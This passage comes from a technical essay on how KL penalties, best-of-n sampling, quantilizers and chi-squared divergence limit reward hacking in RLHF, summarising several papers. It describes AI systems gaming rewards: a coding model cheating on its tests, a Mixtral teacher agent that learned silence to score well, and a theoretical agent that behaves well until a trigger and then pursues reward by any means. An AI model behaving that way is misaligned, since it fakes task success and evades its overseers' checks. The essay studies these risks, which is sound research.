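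They also showed that best-of-*n* is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective if the reward is essentially the logarithm of the rank and β is 1/(*n* − 1). With that reward, the KL penalty does have a cost bound. The logarithm of a rank is never above zero, so an enormous score can't give an output an enormous advantage. Raising the exploit's reward from 10 to 1,000 would not change how often best-of-10 or the quantilizer chooses it, but the tilted policy with β at 1.49 would choose it almost every time. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes their reward more robust to reward hacking.

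*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that best-of-*n* also approximates the tilted policy for the ordinary reward, but only under strong assumptions. The approximation fails badly in the example with the exploit. The paper also warns that a larger *n* can lead to over-optimization, which fits the cost bound. In the example, best-of-1,000 returns the exploit 63% of the time.

To compare the methods without an extreme score, suppose the reference policy has a very large number of outputs, each of them rare, and the reward is the rank *u*. The expected reward is then the proxy win rate, the chance that an answer scores higher than one drawn independently from the reference policy. Best-of-*n* has a win rate of *n*/(*n* + 1) and a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

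| Policy | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Proxy win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 10.0 | 90.91% |
| Tilted policy | 1.40 | 11.0 | 90.95% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.246 | 1.40 | 4.1 | 87.70% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 95.00% |

At a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, best-of-10 comes within 0.04 percentage points of the highest possible win rate. The quantilizer with the same divergence wins less often but keeps the largest density ratio much lower. If developers care about hidden costs and can accept a density ratio of 10, the 0.1-quantilizer wins 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10, as Taylor's quantilizer theorem implies. When rewards are ranks, the choice of method makes only a modest difference.

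Drawing *n* answers for every question takes a lot of computation, so Sessa and colleagues trained a model to produce similar answers in one attempt. Their method estimates an answer's rank by comparing it with a few samples from the reference policy, 16 in one experiment on summaries. An answer that beats all 16 gets the top rank, whether it is one in 50 or one in a million, so an extremely rare exploit gets no extra credit. The trained model only approximates best-of-*n*, so it doesn't necessarily keep every density ratio below *n*.

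They also avoided choosing a large *n* in advance by repeating best-of-two, using the distribution from each round as the reference for the next. Taking the best of two from a distribution that is already best-of-two is the same as taking the best of four from the original. Ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024, and the limit on hidden costs rises from 2 times the original level after one round to 1,024 times after ten.

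### Bounded rewards

The ordinary KL penalty also has a cost bound if the reward can't exceed some maximum or fall below some minimum. The density ratio of the tilted policy is exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, and *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β) under the reference policy, so it is at least exp(*r*_min/β). It follows that

π\*(*y*)/ρ(*y*) ≤ exp((*r*_max − *r*_min)/β).

The same factor, which depends on the range of the reward relative to β, limits the increase in every non-negative hidden cost. In the exploit example, the range is 10, so β must be at least 10/ln 10, or 4.34, to guarantee the 0.1-quantilizer's factor of 10. At that setting, the policy hardly differs from the reference. At a β of 1.49, the guaranteed factor is more than 800, and the exploit actually becomes 430 times as likely.

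Capping the reward helps much more here. If every reward above 1 counts as 1, the exploit and the better answer have the same score, and the penalized policy preserves their original proportions of 1 to 99. A β of 0.434 is now enough to guarantee a factor of 10. It raises the better answer to 52.1%, while the exploit is at 0.5%. As β approaches zero, the better answer's share approaches 99% and the exploit's approaches 1%, the same shares as under the 0.1-quantilizer.

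A second limit keeps the exploit's share from rising any further. If a share *s* of the reference policy's outputs has the maximum reward, then *Z* is at least *s* × exp(*r*_max/β), so no density ratio can exceed 1/*s* at any positive β. Here *s* is 10%. If the reward is 1 for the top fraction *q* and 0 for everything else, the penalized optimum therefore approaches a quantilizer as β approaches zero.

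Rewards for checkable answers already have this form when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the exact optimum of the penalized objective makes no answer more than four times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the limit is 10,000 times. Neither limit applies without the penalty, because the policy may then always give the same correct answer, however rare that answer was under the reference model.

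The coefficients used with learned rewards are too small for the range-based limit to offer much protection. At InstructGPT's default β of 0.02, a reward range of one point allows a density ratio of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Capping such a reward gives useful protection only if the reference policy reaches the cap fairly often.

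## Where a KL penalty fails to give a quantilizer's protection

When the reward is capped, the KL penalty bounds the damage, but reward models usually have no cap. Without one, how well the penalty limits damage depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward *U* as the true utility *V* plus an error *X*, and examines what happens when a few errors are enormous.

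Their answer depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks at least as fast as some exponential as *t* grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

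Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

To build such a policy, pick a high score *t* and let *F*(*t*) be the reference policy's chance of exceeding it. Raise the combined probability of all texts above *t* to *c*/*t*, keeping their proportions, and scale down the rest. The average reward rises by about *c* or more, because a share *c*/*t* of the texts now scores above *t*. The divergence is at most about

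(*c*/*t*) × ln(1/*F*(*t*)).

With a heavy tail, ln(1/*F*(*t*)) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence goes to zero as *t* rises while the gain remains. Since *c* can be any number, the gain has no limit. With an exponential tail, ln(1/*F*(*t*)) grows in proportion to *t*, so the divergence doesn't vanish.

For example, suppose that the reference policy exceeds a score of *t* with probability 1/*t*³.

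| Score *t* | Reference chance of exceeding *t* | New chance | Density ratio above *t* | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 10⁷ | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 10¹³ | 0.0003 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 10¹⁵ | 0.034 | 1,500 |

A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 only from one in a billion to one in 100 million.

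For a heavy-tailed reward, the exponentially tilted policy doesn't exist because its normalizing constant *Z* is infinite, so the penalized objective has no maximum at any β. A real model can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded, but the same problem arises in practice if the highest scores are large enough relative to how rare they are.

If the true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence from the reference policy can hardly change the average utility. The proxy reward then grows without limit while people gain nothing over the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

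The proof also applies to hidden costs, if *U* stands for harm instead of reward. When harm is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy very close to it in KL divergence can do unlimited expected harm. When harm is light-tailed, the identity behind the tilted policy gives a limit. For any positive number *s*,

expected cost under π ≤ [KL(π‖ρ) + ln(average of exp(*s* × cost) under ρ)] / *s*.

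Suppose the cost is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. A policy with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base distribution can raise the expected cost to at most 4.9, while a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it to at most 3.3. The KL limit is useful here, but the designer has to know a good deal about the cost to calculate it. Taylor's bound requires only the average cost under the base distribution.

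### Light tails and measurements on reward models

If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that samples from the reference policy's outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They suggest it could represent a satisficer. It is also a quantilizer, though they don't cite Taylor. If the error is independent of the utility and has a much heavier tail, the average utility of the sampled outputs falls back to the reference level as the threshold rises, because a very high score nearly always comes from a large error on a text of ordinary quality. So a quantilizer with a very small *q* gains nothing from a heavy-tailed proxy either. It still keeps its bound on expected harm, but the bound is very loose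 at such a *q*.

To find out which case applies, the researchers tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the other rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too.

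Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for texts with unusually high Starling scores. If a policy wrote the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.026 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out one that a policy could exploit more.

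The assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of quality is the more doubtful one. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes large errors only on texts within one standard deviation of the average. Those texts then get the highest scores, and quality stops improving no matter how high the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed rewards.

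### When the reference policy is an imitation

In RLHF, the reference policy is only a model of the behaviour that people trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to this model and still act very differently from the people the model imitates.

Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The people's policy diverges from the model by only 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation. Yet a trained policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people's policy.

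Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis that people behave well, there is another that they behave the same way until some event that has never happened, then pursue reward by any means. Both fit the data equally well. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, while diverging from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over its whole life.

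More training data hardly helps. As new events happen, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Quantilizers are less exposed to this problem, at least when *q* isn't tiny. If Δ is 100 bits, or 69 nats, a policy with a total KL limit of 2.3 nats could make the switch about 3.5% of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would make it at most 10 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the time. If the KL limit were 69 nats and *q* were correspondingly small, neither method would prevent the switch.

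Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and its reward was higher when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a suitable coefficient, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never began to learn. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence over the whole conversation.

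When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

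| Comparison by GPT-3.5 | Share judged better |
|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% to 17.7% |

A policy that always did something Mixtral did once in 22,000 conversations would use 10 nats of KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from humans' than from Mixtral's. The experiment supports their claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple.

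They propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference policy to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they couldn't test it. They cite Taylor's paper and describe quantilization as closely related, but their remedy doesn't use it.

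### Natural sentences and harmful plans

Another objection is that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but barely limits plans, so that a model could carry out a blatant exploit in fluent prose. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how far this is true. The divergence for a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(π‖ρ) = E_π Σₜ KL(π(·|*y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ ρ(·|*y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁)).

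A penalty added up over tokens is therefore a penalty on the whole text, including any plan in it. If the reference policy would almost never follow a plan, the plan incurs a large penalty even when every sentence is fluent.

But many bad plans aren't that unlikely. Suppose that a coding model cheats on its tests in one program out of 1,000, and training makes it cheat every time, in the same ways as before. The divergence is 6.9 nats, whether the program has 100 tokens or 10,000. At InstructGPT's default β of 0.02, the penalty subtracts only 0.14 points of reward. The gibberish in the earlier example had a divergence of 221 nats, so the penalty discourages it far more strongly. A quantilizer would limit the cheating to 1% of programs at *q* = 0.1, but would allow it every time at *q* = 0.001.

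The objection is stronger when developers average the penalty over tokens, because a longer text can then diverge more in total. Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total divergence. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the limit, the divergence per token fell, yet the 20-nat teacher was silent in a larger share of its turns.

The same applies to an agent that acts in the world. The chain rule still holds because the world responds to a given action in the same way under both policies. But small changes can add up. Suppose an automatic insulin pump lowers each dose by a tenth of its usual standard deviation. If the doses are normally distributed and independent, each change adds only 0.005 nats to the KL divergence. After 1,000 doses, the divergence is 5 nats and the total amount of insulin is 3.2 standard deviations below its usual average, a level the reference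 policy would reach about once in 1,300 times.

### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers replace the reference model with the latest policy during training, and each reset weakens the guarantee. If each of five stages allows a density ratio of up to 10, the ratio to the original model can reach 100,000. An output that the original model produced once in a million answers could then appear once in 10, and a sixth stage could make it certain.

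A KL limit can fail sooner. If each stage allows 2.3 nats, the probability of the same output could reach about 20% after one stage and 100% after two.

To keep the overall ratio within 10 over five stages, developers would have to limit each stage to a ratio of 1.58. They could also measure the harm again after each stage and treat the new model as the new base distribution, but rare harms require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a model gives harmful answers less than once in 10,000 times, they would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none harmful.

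### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Two groups have proposed replacing or supplementing KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ π(*y*) [π(*y*)/ρ(*y*)] − 1.

For a quantilizer, every ratio is 1/*q*, so the chi-squared divergence is 1/*q* − 1, or 9 when *q* is 0.1. The table shows how common a harmful output could become under three limits that a 0.1-quantilizer exactly meets.

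| Rate under the reference policy | Every ratio at most 10 | χ² at most 9 | KL at most 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0095% | 13% |

The chi-squared limit is much stricter than the KL limit on rare outputs, but it still doesn't keep every cost within a fixed multiple of its original level. It guarantees that

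expected cost under π ≤ expected cost under ρ + (standard deviation of the cost under ρ) × √χ².

The designer therefore needs to know both the average and the variance of the hidden cost. This is less than a KL limit requires, and it works for some heavy-tailed costs, such as one that exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to limit reward hacking. They assume that the proxy has a correlation *r* with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − *r*²) times an uncorrelated error. A new policy can change the average error by at most √χ², so

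true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. But developers can't observe the true reward, so they have to estimate *r*. A catastrophe too rare to appear in their data won't affect that estimate.

Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the share of time an agent spends in each state and taking each action. They penalize the average ratio between the two policies' shares, whereas Kosoy had penalized the largest ratio in 2018. They estimate the average with a second network that learns to tell the policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the true reward under each penalty at its best coefficient.

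| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | **−1.15** |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | **−11.17** |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | **−47.6** |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | **9.17** |
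| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | **16.94** | – | – |

In the pandemic and insulin tasks, including states in the penalty mattered more than changing the divergence. In the insulin task, as described above, small changes in dosing led to very different glucose levels. For RLHF, penalties with and without states are equivalent because a whole answer counts as one action. There, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs. A developer couldn't pick the best coefficient this way without knowing the true reward, but the chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of coefficients.

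Laidlaw and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper as an alternative way to avoid reward hacking, but they derive their own penalty from the correlation between rewards. The citation is therefore weak evidence that her proposal influenced the penalty's design. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO. The resulting method, χPO, replaces DPO's log *z* with *z* + log *z*, where *z* is the density ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the largest density ratio at χPO's optimum is 1 + *R*/β up to a constant factor, while the KL penalty alone allows exp(*R*/β). With *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal 21 and about 485 million.

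In one of their examples, the reference policy gives a safe answer half of the time and a worthless answer once in 200 times. The reward model correctly scores the safe answer 0.5, wrongly scores the worthless answer 1, and scores everything else 0. With β at 0.05, the KL-penalized optimum gives the worthless answer 99.5% of the time, while the optimum with both penalties gives it about 5% of the time. Raising β to 0.2 lowers the KL-penalized optimum's rate to 10%.

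They then trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods performed about equally well at DPO's usual setting of one pass with β at 0.05. The new penalty mainly prevented the collapse that followed longer training or a smaller β. Part of this advantage may have arisen because χPO restrained the policy more strongly at the same β, since its policies stayed closer to the reference.

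Their bound on the density ratio is close to a quantilizer's, but they derive it from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which is about how far to trust estimates made from a fixed set of data. They don't mention Taylor or quantilizers in the derivation.

### Choosing among samples from the reference policy

The cost bound of best-of-*n* sampling holds whatever rule developers use to pick one of the *n* answers. To avoid answers whose high scores are probably mistakes, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the reward estimate for answers unlike the reference policy's typical ones, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted estimate. The paper presents the adjustment as pessimism about uncertain rewards, which Huang and colleagues also use.

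Taylor's influence is easier to establish in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizing agent and thank Taylor for comments on quantilization. They leave open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

### The case for keeping KL

Stricter limits also restrict harmless changes. The change of style in the earlier 200-token answer has a KL divergence of 19 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 190 million, because density ratios multiply from token to token while their logarithms add. A chi-squared limit of 9 would rule out this change along with the harmful ones. A divergence this large is also hard to estimate from samples, since a few rare texts with large ratios can dominate the average.

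Some alternatives to KL give less protection. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how rare the outputs were. With a limit on that distance, the optimal agent raises the probability only of actions that are best according to the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that outputs that were impossible under the reference policy stay impossible.

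Kwa and colleagues add that training may never find the policies in their theorem, which are only one of many families with high proxy reward. They also say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. But bounding the reward has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

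Korbak and colleagues give a different, Bayesian reason to prefer KL, which is that no other penalty leads to the posterior that combines the reference policy with exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. However, errors in the reward carry over to that posterior. At β = 1, a text that the reward model scores 10 points too high becomes about 22,000 times as likely, relative to other texts, as it should be.
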